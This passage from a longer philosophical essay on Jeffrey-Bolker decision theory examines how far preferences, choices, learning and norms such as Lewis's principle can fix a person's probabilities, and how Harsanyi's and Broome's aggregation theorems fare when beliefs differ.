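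Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died. A sum of money is worth its amount in dollars to him if she lives, but only the square root of that amount if she dies. He thinks she is equally likely to live or die. He would rather win $100 if some event with a probability of 1/10 happens, which it can only if she lives, than win $100 if she dies. The first bet is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him and the second is worth 1/2 × 10 = 5. If the prize is $9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the second. The decision theorist can see that something is wrong, because his bets seem to show that he finds the event more likely than her death when the prize is $100 and less likely when it is $9.

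His bets would also look absurd if he decided to renounce the world after her death and wanted as little money as possible. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because a bet on something impossible could never win him money he didn't want.

In other cases the bets seem reasonable and still give the wrong probability, as Iris's did. If money would be worth half as much to him after her death, he will bet as if her chance of survival were 2/3, although he thinks it is 1/2. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will bet as if he were certain that she would live. Baccelli points out that we can't tell from the bets whether he thinks her death is impossible or would find money worthless if she died.

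A ranking of news would distinguish these last two possibilities. If Mr Smith were certain that his wife would live, he would rank the news of her survival no higher than his present prospects. If he is afraid that she will die, he would be delighted to learn that she had survived. By the averaging axiom, his preference for this news over his present prospects shows that he gives her death a positive probability, which his bets didn't reveal. It doesn't show how great that probability is.

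We could work out his beliefs from his bets if we knew what extra money was worth to him in each case. If he bets at odds of two to one on her survival and values extra money half as much if she dies, he must think survival and death equally likely. Conversely, if we knew his beliefs, we could work out how the value of money changed. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) calls this a duality between identifying beliefs and identifying the relative value of additional money in different states.

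Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a way to find out what money is worth to Mr Smith if she survives the operation and if she dies, and Baccelli discusses it in detail. Mr Smith first ranks ordinary bets, which gives us the product of probability and utility for each outcome. He then ranks imaginary lotteries whose prizes specify both the money and the outcome of the operation. One such lottery offers a one-in-three chance of "she lives and I receive $100" and a two-in-three chance of "she dies and I receive nothing". Because the odds are stated, his preferences reveal only his utilities, not his own opinion of her chances. If he values money within each outcome the same way in both rankings, we can divide the products by the utilities to find his probabilities.

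Nobody could give Mr Smith a choice between these lotteries, because nobody can make his wife live or die with the stated chances. He could not even show by choosing whether he prefers "she lives and I receive $100" to "she dies and I receive nothing". Baccelli concludes that when people can't influence an event, their choices alone cannot fully identify their beliefs about it. He considers this a problem for economics, which often restricts itself to preferences that choices can reveal but also relies on assumptions about people's beliefs.

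Jeffrey's theory never restricted preferences to choices, yet it leaves the tilt undetermined. So although Mr Smith's case requires going beyond choice, some ways of doing so are not enough.

### What a few choices can tell us

Someone who knew nothing about Ada except her complete ranking could infer only what all her representing pairs have in common, such as her probability for heads. In practice, we see only which option a person takes from those available, and often don't know how she would have ranked the rest.

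For example, suppose we watch the traveller go left. Even if we know the values of the four destinations and assume that her choice is independent of which world she is in, we learn only that

p − 0.5(1 − p) > −p + 0.5(1 − p),

where p is her probability for Left World. This simplifies to p > 1/3. If we could change the destinations and watch her choose again, we could narrow the range, provided we still knew how much she valued each one. If we don't know what the destinations are worth to her, her choice is compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

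Researchers face this problem when they try to infer aims from records of what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method, looks for rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with methods that economists use for the same purpose.

Sometimes the rewards are clear enough for us to infer beliefs from choices. The paper cites a study of professional tennis players, who choose where and how to serve. If we assume that a player wants to win the game, we can work out from her serves how she thinks different strategies affect her chances. That assumption is much safer than assuming that Ben cares about a cake equally whatever the weather, because a professional's goal on court is reasonably clear.

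More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities and then infer the rewards. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, but the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly. The mistake may show only when circumstances change and people don't act as the model predicts.

Even correct beliefs do not determine the rewards. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′, and β the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the rewards

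r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′)p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

lead to the same choices as the original ones, where the sum is over all the states that could come next. The second term is a bonus for reaching the next state, and the third takes the same bonus back when the agent leaves it. If we add up the discounted rewards over an indefinitely long future, all the bonuses cancel except the charge −h(s) for the state she starts in. She has to pay that charge whatever she does, so it cannot affect her choices.

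The paper cites a 2021 proof that we can remove this freedom, apart from an added constant, by watching the agent in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different effects. But this requires knowing how likely she thinks each effect is, so it can't help us distinguish two people who differ only in that one has Ada's probabilities and the other has Ben's.

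## Whether learning from evidence can tell the pairs apart

Beliefs and values seem to change for different reasons. When Ada hears a good forecast, she becomes more confident of sun, but she doesn't come to enjoy sun more. If probability is the part of her outlook that responds to evidence, we might be able to identify it by watching her learn.

### Learning something for certain

The learning rule Nesov used is called conditioning. An agent who learns E adopts the probabilities she already had conditional on E, so her new probability for X is P(X and E)/P(E). *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) treats preferences the same way. After learning E, you should rank X above Y if you used to rank "X and E" above "Y and E". For example, suppose you would rather take white wine to a dinner if your hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. Once they tell you it is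 fish, you should prefer white.

Bradley assumes that preferences are unbounded, so that each agent has only one probability function. We can work out what happens without this assumption. A tilt multiplies the probability of "X and E" by 1 + cV(X and E) and the probability of E by 1 + cV(E). Dividing one by the other gives

P′(X given E) = P(X given E) × [1 + cV(X and E)]/[1 + cV(E)].

After learning E, one agent ranks each proposition X by V(X and E) and the other by V′(X and E). A tilt never changes the order of desirabilities, so if the agents had the same preferences before learning E, they still do afterward.

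For example, suppose Kit has also submitted a paper and shares all of Eve's preferences, but her outlook is Eve's with a tilt of 1/10. Each now learns that Alice is handling her paper.

| Verdict | Eve before | Eve after | Kit before | Kit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.45 | about 0.58 |
| Revision | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | about 0.26 |
| Rejected | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | about 0.16 |

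Both become more hopeful, and neither changes how much she values one verdict compared with another. Kit's probabilities respond to the news as probabilities should, so we have no reason to think Eve's are the real ones.

### What certainty does to the ranking

Once Eve is certain that Alice has her paper, "Alice has it" is no longer news, and its desirability must equal that of the tautology. Wolfgang Spohn and Bolker raised a puzzle about this with Jeffrey. Suppose someone prefers performing an act to her present prospects, decides to perform it and becomes certain that she will. The act now has the same desirability as the tautology, so she seems to have become indifferent to the act she chose. Jeffrey (1977) replied in *A note on the kinematics of preference* by distinguishing her desirabilities before she made up her mind from those afterwards. Her later indifference reflects only her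 certainty that she is performing the act.

For the same reason, we have to reset the zero before comparing Eve and Kit again. Eve's prospects have improved by 1.625, so we subtract this from all her desirabilities. The tilt that turns her new outlook into Kit's is then c/(1 + cV(E)) = 0.1/1.1625 ≈ 0.086. Good news reduces a positive tilt and bad news increases it, but the two outlooks still represent the same preferences.

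*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* objects that Jeffrey's reply leaves an agent unable to compare acts she is sure she won't perform. Dropping propositions from the ranking can also make her beliefs harder to infer. In the version of the example where Ada feared a one-in-a-million calamity and hoped for an equally unlikely windfall, her preferences fixed the probability of an otherwise uneventful sunny day to within about 0.0005 of one half. If she learns that neither will happen, her remaining preferences are compatible with any probability of sun strictly between 0 and 1. But if we remember her earlier preferences and know that she learned by conditioning, we can infer that she still thinks sun and rain about equally likely. So we can infer more from an agent's history than from her current ranking alone, although we can't use it to separate two pairs that represented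 the same preferences from the start.

### Uncertain evidence

Evidence often makes us more confident without making us certain of anything we could put into words. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes walking down Broadway with his wife and noticing police, cameramen and a slight, distinguished man with a moustache, who came over and shook hands. They ended up with no doubt that he was Mayor Dinkins, but they could not have listed the sights and sounds that persuaded them, so they had no proposition about those sensations to condition on.

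Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. Take a set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes their probabilities directly, while the probability of everything else given each of them stays the same. If P* is the new probability, then

P*(X) = P(X given E₁)P*(E₁) + P(X given E₂)P*(E₂) + …

If one of these propositions reaches probability 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

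Suppose a fairly reliable forecast raises Ada's probability for sun from 0.5 to 0.8. This multiplies her odds on sun by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1. If the forecast also multiplies Ben's odds by 4, they rise from 3:1 to 12:1, and his probability rises from 0.75 to 12/13, or about 0.92. Ada's prospects now have a desirability of 0.6. Relative to that level, sun has a desirability of 0.4 and rain −1.6. A tilt of 5/13 turns her new probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, into 12/13 and 1/13, so Ben's outlook still represents her preferences.

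This works because Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every proposition that implies E₁ by one number, of every proposition that implies E₂ by another, and so on. If the evidence does not change how good those propositions are relative to one another, we can multiply their products Q by the same numbers. Ben's original probability was P + cQ, and multiplying all three measures by these numbers preserves that relation. We then only need to rescale the probabilities and reset the zero of the desirability scale.

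If the forecast had moved both Ada and Ben to a 0.8 probability of sun, their preferences would still agree. They care only about sun and rain, and any probability of sun strictly between 0 and 1 fits their ranking, so the forecast doesn't change it.

Eve and Kit care about three verdicts, so they provide a better test. At first both prefer a revision to "accepted or rejected". Suppose a rumour then raises each one's probability of acceptance to 1/2, without changing the relative probabilities of revision and rejection. Eve now prefers "accepted or rejected", which has a desirability of 2.8 for her, compared with 2 for a revision. Kit still prefers a revision, which has a desirability of 1.67 for her, compared with about −0.07 for "accepted or rejected", so their preferences now differ.

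The rumour multiplied Eve's odds on acceptance by 3 but Kit's by only 11/9. If it had also multiplied Kit's by 3, her probability of acceptance would have risen to about 0.71 and her preference would have reversed too. So changes in preference can reveal how strongly each of them responded to the rumour, but not how confident she was before she heard it.

### When people agree about the strength of evidence

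Eve and Kit can also disagree about how strongly one proposition supports another. They agree that "Alice has it" is twice as likely given acceptance as given rejection. But learning that Alice has it multiplies Eve's odds on acceptance against non-acceptance by 1.8 and Kit's by about 1.69, because non-acceptance includes both revision and rejection, and they disagree about how likely each is.

To see when such disagreements arise, we can compare the probability of evidence E given a hypothesis H before and after a tilt:

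P′(E given H) = P(E given H) × [1 + cV(E and H)]/[1 + cV(H)].

The two probabilities are equal if E makes no difference to how good H is. A forecast, for example, usually doesn't matter in itself once we know the weather. If Eve hoped for Alice for another reason, such as friendship, she and Kit could disagree about how strongly Alice's involvement favours acceptance over rejection. Their preferences would still match after both learned who had their papers, because conditioning preserves the equivalence.

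### When conditional beliefs change too

Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that conditioning is right only if we have become certain of E and our probabilities given E have not changed. Bradley notes that the second condition can fail when the way we learn something affects us. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by stepping on it may change many of her opinions, and not only because she now knows that it is there. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that our probabilities given E should sometimes change, because learning that E is true may also change our views about what makes it true. If this change only redistributes probability among more specific ways for E to be true, we can apply the same factors to those more specific propositions, and Eve's and Kit's preferences would still coincide.

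Bradley proves that if someone's preferences are unbounded, and her preferences on the supposition of each of E₁, E₂ and so on are unchanged, then her new probabilities follow Jeffrey's rule, with a matching rule for desirabilities. In that case, her preferences show that her beliefs conditional on each of E₁, E₂ and so on haven't changed either. There is a counterexample in which her preferences are bounded, so the result can fail without that assumption.

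Suppose Ada's sister may come to the picnic. Ada doesn't care whether she does, and thinks sun and rain equally likely either way. Overnight, Ada adopts Ben's probabilities and desirabilities on the supposition that her sister comes, but keeps her own on the supposition that her sister stays away. Her preferences on each supposition stay the same, because she and Ben rank everything alike. Yet her probability for sun given that her sister comes has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, contrary to Jeffrey's rule. No single tilt can undo this, because it would also alter her beliefs on the other supposition. So Ada's conditional beliefs and values can change even if her conditional preferences don't.

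### Known chances

Two people who start with different probabilities for an event can reach the same one if both defer to the same authority. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that chance should be such an authority. Under his principle, if you know the chance of an event and have no further information about how it turns out, your credence in it should equal that chance.

Suppose Ada follows this principle. Let C be the proposition that the chance of sun is 0.8. Her probability for sun given C is then 0.8, and C has a desirability of 0.6 for her. The formula for conditioning gives Ben a probability of 0.8 × 1.5/1.3 = 12/13, so he violates the principle. More generally, suppose that P(A given C) is x because C states that the chance of A is x, where x is neither 0 nor 1. The tilted probability is

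P′(A given C) = x[1 + cV(A and C)]/[1 + cV(C)].

This equals x only if c is zero or A makes no difference to how good things are given C. So if A does make a difference, at most one representing pair can satisfy the principle.

Ada and Ben both follow the principle for a fair coin that neither cares about. But suppose Ada tosses the coin to decide who washes up, and her day will be better by 0.2 if it lands heads and worse by 0.2 if it lands tails. Someone with Ada's preferences and a tilt of 1/2 would give heads a probability of 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. She would be as certain as Ada that the coin was fair, since a tilt can't make a certain proposition uncertain, but she would still think it more likely than not to land in her favour.

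If we know that someone is certain the coin is fair, cares how it lands and follows Lewis's principle, we can therefore determine her tilt by choosing the pair that gives heads a probability of 1/2. This resembles using a judgement of comparative confidence, except that we infer the judgement from a norm instead of asking her for it.

### Observed frequencies

Another norm, calibration, compares probabilities with what happens. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.8 occur. Suppose 80 of 100 days with the same forecast as the day of the picnic were sunny. If Ada takes this record as a guide, she gives sun a probability of 0.8. If Ben has updated on the same record and still shares her preferences, he gives sun a probability of 12/13. The record looks like good evidence that he is overconfident.

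But suppose Ben cares only about the picnic, and he and Ada both think the chance of sun is 0.8 on every day with this forecast. He will then give sun a probability of 0.8 on each of the other days, as Ada does. His record on those days will be as good as hers, and a single picnic is too little evidence to show that he is overconfident about the days that matter to him.

Making Ada care about more days would give us a longer record, but it would also narrow the range of probabilities that fit her preferences. Suppose she is planning 100 picnics, each with an independent chance of 1/2 of sun, and each sunny day adds 1 to desirability while each rainy day subtracts 1. Her desirabilities then run from −100 to 100, so a tilt must lie between −1/100 and 1/100. Anyone with her preferences must initially give sun on any one of these days a probability between 0.495 and 0.505. This range changes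 little as long as sunny and rainy days stay roughly balanced, and we could not detect such a small error in 100 days. Calibration is therefore a weak test, because the probabilities can differ greatly only for events that matter a lot compared with everything else in the ranking, and such events are usually too rare to provide a long record.

To check a person's calibration, we also need to know what probabilities she assigned. We would usually have to ask her, because her preferences don't determine them.

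### Do people follow the norms?

Lewis's principle and the norm of calibration are about what people should believe. We can use them to infer what someone does believe only if we assume that she follows them. A defender of this approach could say that we have to assume people are fairly rational to interpret them at all. We already assume that Ada's preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, so it may seem a small further step to assume that she matches her credences to known chances.

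However, her preferences can satisfy all the axioms whether or not she takes this step. If we always assumed that people followed Lewis's principle, we could never describe anyone as a wishful thinker about a known chance. Whenever Ben seemed too confident that a fair coin would land in his favour, we would have to conclude that he gave that outcome a probability of 1/2 and that his values were different from what we first thought.

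The assumption is more reasonable for some people than for others. A bookmaker probably follows the principle even when she has money at stake. A parent waiting for the result of a child's operation may know the hospital's success rate and still be far more hopeful or fearful than it warrants. But the principle can fix the tilt only when someone cares about the outcome, which is also when hope and fear are most likely to distort her beliefs.

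## When two people can be said to agree about probabilities

If Ada's preferences don't determine how likely she thinks sun is, it is unclear what it would mean for someone else to agree with her about it. To allow for the freedom in Bolker's theorem, Broome proposes counting people as agreeing about probabilities if we can choose a representing pair for each of them so that all the pairs contain the same probability function.

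By this definition, people can agree even if they seem to have different beliefs and want opposite things. Suppose Lou, a gardener who hopes for rain, gives sun a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of −2/3, and rain a desirability of 2. Ada hopes for sun and gives it a probability of 1/2. A tilt of 1/2 raises her probability to 3/4, so she and Lou agree. We could instead apply a tilt of 1/2 to Lou, which would lower his probability for sun to 1/2 and change his desirabilities to −1 for sun and 1 for rain.

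Other disagreements remain under every transformation. Suppose Ada and Lou see a bent coin. Neither cares how it lands, and both consider it unconnected with the weather. Ada gives heads a probability of 0.8 and Lou gives it 0.2. A tilt never changes the probability of a neutral proposition, so no choice of representing pairs can make their probabilities for heads equal.

Agreement in this sense is also not transitive. Suppose two of Ada's friends care only about a chess match, and one gives sun a probability of 3/4 while the other gives it 1/4. If all three think alike about everything else, Ada agrees with each friend, because a suitable tilt can change her probability for sun to either value. But the friends don't agree with each other, because they are neutral about the weather and so no tilt can change their probabilities for sun. A group agrees only if one probability function fits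 all its members.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Broome used this definition to test a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of a group and of each of its members obey expected utility theory. He also assumed what economists call the Pareto condition, under which the group is indifferent between A and B if every member is, and prefers A if some members prefer A and the rest are indifferent. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which he took as support for utilitarianism.

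The reason is similar to our earlier argument that the permitted weights on probability lie on a straight line. Unanimity makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. A lottery averages the utilities of the group and of every member at the same odds, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, preserves all such averages.

Harsanyi assumed that the probabilities were known. His theorem breaks down when people have different beliefs, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain. Zuber (2015) also finds that, within a wide class of theories of choice under uncertainty, individual preferences can be combined only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

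Ada and Lou show why unanimity is less compelling when beliefs differ. Let D be the proposition that either it is sunny and the bent coin lands heads, or it rains and the coin lands tails. Ada expects heads, so for her D makes sun more likely, and its desirability is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. Lou expects tails, so for him D makes rain more likely. On the pair that gives him even chances of sun and rain, D's desirability is also 0.6. Both would welcome D, but only because they disagree about the coin. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. If Ada and Lou shared any opinion about the coin, D would be as bad for one as it was good for the other.

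One response, the ex post approach, is to respect unanimity only about outcomes, so that the group takes account of what people want but not of what they believe. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that this is compatible with respecting unanimity about uncertain prospects when the probabilities are known, but not in general. Broome once argued for the approach, but it can't be used in Jeffrey's theory, which has no outcomes free of beliefs.

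*Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse 2003) shows that if we treat the propositions at some level of detail as outcomes, the group's preference may keep reversing as we add detail. If we treat D as an outcome, Ada and Lou both like it, so the group does too. If we divide D into its two parts and average their opinions of the coin, heads has a probability of 1/2, their values for sun and rain cancel, and the group is neutral. If D also had a small drawback, the group would oppose it at this finer level of detail.

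### What Broome proved

Broome's version of the theorem applies when the group's preferences and each member's preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms. He also assumes that people's interests are minimally independent, meaning that each member cares about some proposition that everyone else is neutral about.

With these assumptions and the Pareto condition, the group's product Q is always a weighted sum of the members' products, with positive weights:

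Q_group = e₁Q₁ + e₂Q₂ + …

If everyone, including the group, has the same probability function, we can divide both sides by it. The group's desirability is then a weighted sum of the members' desirabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If we can transform the probabilities so that they agree, we can do the same after the transformation. Broome adds that this agreement is necessary as well as sufficient. *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism* (Bradley 2003) also proves this.

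The same assumptions imply that everyone agrees on the probability of any proposition that all of them find neutral. Suppose everyone is neutral about A, but the group gives it a probability of 1/2 and one member, Max, gives it 0.8. By Liapounoff's theorem, there is another proposition B that everyone finds neutral and to which everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Take a piece of good news that matters only to Max. We can shrink it, A and B in proportion so that the three are incompatible, and then form the disjunction of the good news with each of A and B. The other members are neutral about both disjunctions, and the group is indifferent between them because it thinks A and B equally likely. But Max prefers the disjunction with B, because he thinks B less likely than A and so it dilutes his good news less. The Pareto condition requires the group to share Max's preference, so the group's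 indifference violates it.

Broome needs two much stronger assumptions to extend this agreement to all propositions. First, every member's preferences must be unbounded in both directions. Second, for every proposition A and every member, there must be a proposition that that member finds exactly as good as A and everyone else finds neutral.

These assumptions lead to agreement roughly as follows. We start with any proposition and, for each member, add some news that matters only to her and is just good or bad enough to make the result neutral for her. If her preferences are unbounded, this news can be so extreme that it needs only a tiny probability. Broome proves that everyone else must also give it a tiny probability. The final proposition is neutral for everyone, so everyone agrees about its probability. It differs from the original only by pieces of negligible probability, so they must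 agree about the original's probability too. If a member's preferences are bounded, the added news can't always be so unlikely, and the members may disagree.

Both assumptions are hard to believe. Nearly everyone thinks a nuclear war would be terrible, but the independence assumption requires there to be something just as bad for one person that everyone else is indifferent to. Broome also thinks it would be a big coincidence if everyone had unbounded preferences. Bradley derives agreement from a different condition, that the rankings are separable in a particular sense, so he too needs more than unanimity.

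### A group that respects unanimity without adding utilities

Broome's first counterexample shows what can happen when preferences are bounded. Suppose a dial will stop somewhere between 0 and 1. Max wants it to stop in the upper half, and Nina wants it to stop in the middle, between 1/4 and 3/4. Each gives the result they want a desirability of 1 and any other result −1, and both think the probability that the dial stops in a given interval equals the interval's length. The table lists their desirabilities for each quarter and the probabilities and desirabilities that Broome assigns to the group.

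| Quarter | Max's V | Nina's V | Group's P | Group's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 |

In terms of measures, Q_group = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) and P_group = P + ¼(Q₁ − Q₂), where P is the probability that Max and Nina share, Q₁ is Max's product and Q₂ is Nina's. Dividing gives the group's desirability for any proposition:

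V_group = 2(V₁ + V₂)/(4 + V₁ − V₂)

This depends only on how good the proposition is for Max and for Nina. It increases with both because V₁ and V₂ stay within the range from −1 to 1, so the group respects unanimity.

Yet no transformations make the group's desirability the sum of Max's and Nina's. Suppose some did. The second quarter is neutral for the group, so Max's loss there would have to equal Nina's gain; call this amount p. In the fourth quarter, Max's gain would have to equal Nina's loss; call this q. The first quarter would then be worth −(p + q) to the group and the third p + q. These are the group's worst and best results, and they are still equally far from zero, so its tilt must be 0 and only its unit can have changed.

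In the table, the group's desirability is −2/3 for the lower half of the dial and 2/5 for the upper half. In the new unit, these become −(2/3)(p + q) and (2/5)(p + q). Nina is neutral about both halves, so these values would have to equal Max's desirabilities, −p and q. But then p and q would add up to 16/15 of p + q, which is impossible.

The group therefore can't agree with its members about probabilities, even though Max and Nina agree with each other. The reason is that the available probabilities for Max, Nina and the group form three lines in the space of measures, and these meet only in pairs:

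| Quarter | Max and Nina | Max and the group | Nina and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Each column gives the only probability function on which that pair can agree. The three functions are the corners of a triangle, and the group's original probability is halfway along one side. In Bolker's picture, each side of the triangle lies in the plane of all linear combinations of one party's P and Q. Any two of these planes meet only along the line from the origin through the corner they share, so only the zero vector lies in all three.

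Max and Nina could form a group that does add their utilities. If the group keeps the same Q but adopts the probability they share, its desirability becomes ½(V₁ + V₂). Unanimity allows the group to do this but doesn't require it to.

In Broome's second counterexample, the two members' preferences are unbounded, so their probabilities are fixed. One member gives the lower half of the dial a probability of 3/8 and the other gives it 5/8. A group that gives it 1/2 can still respect unanimity, because the members' preferences are closely aligned, but no group preferences can be represented by a sum of the members' utilities. The assumption that fails here is strong independence.

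### Why more freedom makes the theorem harder to prove

Broome was surprised that he needed unbounded preferences, because he had expected a wider choice of utility functions to make it easier to find some that add up. But the choice is wider because a ranking of propositions contains less information than a ranking of gambles. The Pareto condition therefore applies to fewer comparisons, and more kinds of group can satisfy it.

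This led Broome to suspect that the usual theorem depends on requiring groups to respect unanimity about gambles that are causally impossible. The dial example supports him. Suppose a fair coin could make the dial stop in the upper half if it landed heads and in the lower half if it landed tails. With the desirabilities above, this gamble is worth 0 to both Max and Nina, so they are indifferent between it and their present prospects. It is worth (1/2 × 2/5) − (1/2 × 2/3) = −2/15 to the group. The group therefore violates unanimity about the gamble, though not about any proposition. If coins can't control the dial, it is not obvious that the group has done anything wrong.

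Broome has more confidence in a version of the theorem about what is good for people instead of what they prefer. He argues that comparing how good uncertain prospects are for different people assumes a single set of probabilities, so there is no disagreement to overcome. Bradley (2022) likewise says in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* that versions of the theorem for uncertain prospects define expected well-being relative to a shared probability measure. This avoids the problem by settling whose probabilities to use before applying the theorem.

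### Adding people's arrows

Demski suggested another way to combine preferences when beliefs differ. In his diagram of arrows, we form a coalition by adding the members' arrows for each proposition, which adds both their probabilities and their products. For two people, the coalition's desirability for A is

[P₁(A)V₁(A) + P₂(A)V₂(A)] / [P₁(A) + P₂(A)],

an average in which each person's desirability has more weight the more likely she thinks A is. An attraction of this method is that after the coalition learns something, members who thought it likely automatically gain influence. Demski believed that the method would work but had not checked the details.

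Broome's first counterexample is a coalition of this kind. If we give Max a tilt of 1/2 and Nina a tilt of −1/2, their probabilities become the second and third columns of the last table. The group's probabilities are the averages of these, and its Q is the average of the products. So adding arrows can respect unanimity without producing a sum of utilities.

It also means that the coalition's preferences depend on which representing pairs we add. With no tilts, the coalition is indifferent between the lower half of the dial, which is bad only for Max, and the two outer quarters, which are bad only for Nina. Both have a desirability of −1/2. With tilts of 1/2 and −1/2, the lower half has a desirability of −2/3 and the outer quarters −2/5, so the coalition now prefers the outer quarters, even though Max's and Nina's preferences haven't changed. Unless something besides their preferences fixes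 their tilts, the method doesn't determine what the coalition prefers.

Some choices of tilt even violate unanimity. Suppose Nina's desirabilities are ten times as large, and we give her a tilt of 0 and Max a tilt of 0.9. Take two propositions that were originally worth 5 each to Nina, and 0 and 1 respectively to Max. Max prefers the second and Nina is indifferent, so the coalition should prefer the second. But the coalition's desirability is 5/2 = 2.5 for the first and 6/2.9, or about 2.1, for the second. The tilt raises Max's probability for the second proposition, which gives his small desirability more weight in the average and Nina's large one less. We can avoid this by adding the pairs in which their probabilities coincide, but then we are adding utilities again.

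If no such pairs exist, adding arrows can fail for every choice of tilt. For Ada and Lou with the bent coin, we use the pairs that give each of them an even chance of sun.

| Proposition | Ada's P | Ada's V | Lou's P | Lou's V | Coalition's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and heads | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Sun and tails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |

Ada and Lou are each indifferent between the two propositions, but the coalition strongly prefers the first because it gives most of the weight to Ada if the coin lands heads and to Lou if it lands tails. A tilt would multiply both of Ada's probabilities by one number and both of Lou's by another, so their relative weights would still differ between the two rows. Sun would still be good for Ada and bad for Lou, so the coalition would not become indifferent.

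But a group can preserve unanimity even when its members' probabilities can't be made to agree. The group in Broome's second counterexample is also a plain average of its members' pairs. Its two members have different probabilities, but whenever each ranks two propositions equally, either the ratio of one member's probability to the other's is the same for both propositions, or the members agree on the propositions' desirability, so the weights make no difference. For Ada and Lou, by contrast, that ratio is 4:1 for one proposition and 1:4 for the other.

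### Agreement and the three views

The bent coin is a problem for the view that probability and value are only coordinates on a single attitude. No choice of coordinates makes Ada and Lou agree about heads, so at least some talk of belief describes a real difference between them. A defender can reply that people believe whatever holds in all their representing pairs. But then there is no fact about whether Ada and Lou also disagree about the weather, even if Lou says he expects sun and Ada says she has no idea.

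One can try to separate belief from value by using a richer set of preferences that includes the gamble on the dial. This gamble reveals a difference between the group and its members that their rankings of propositions do not settle. But such gambles also help to force the group to add utilities, so accepting them as evidence about belief affects how a group should treat its members, unless we exempt them from the Pareto condition.

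For a realist about belief, Broome's definition is a test of whether people's preferences are compatible with agreement, not of whether they agree. Ada's preferences, for example, are compatible with her agreeing with either of her two friends about the weather. But if agreeing about the weather means having the same degree of belief, she can't agree with both while they disagree with each other. We would have to ask her which of them, if either, she agrees with.
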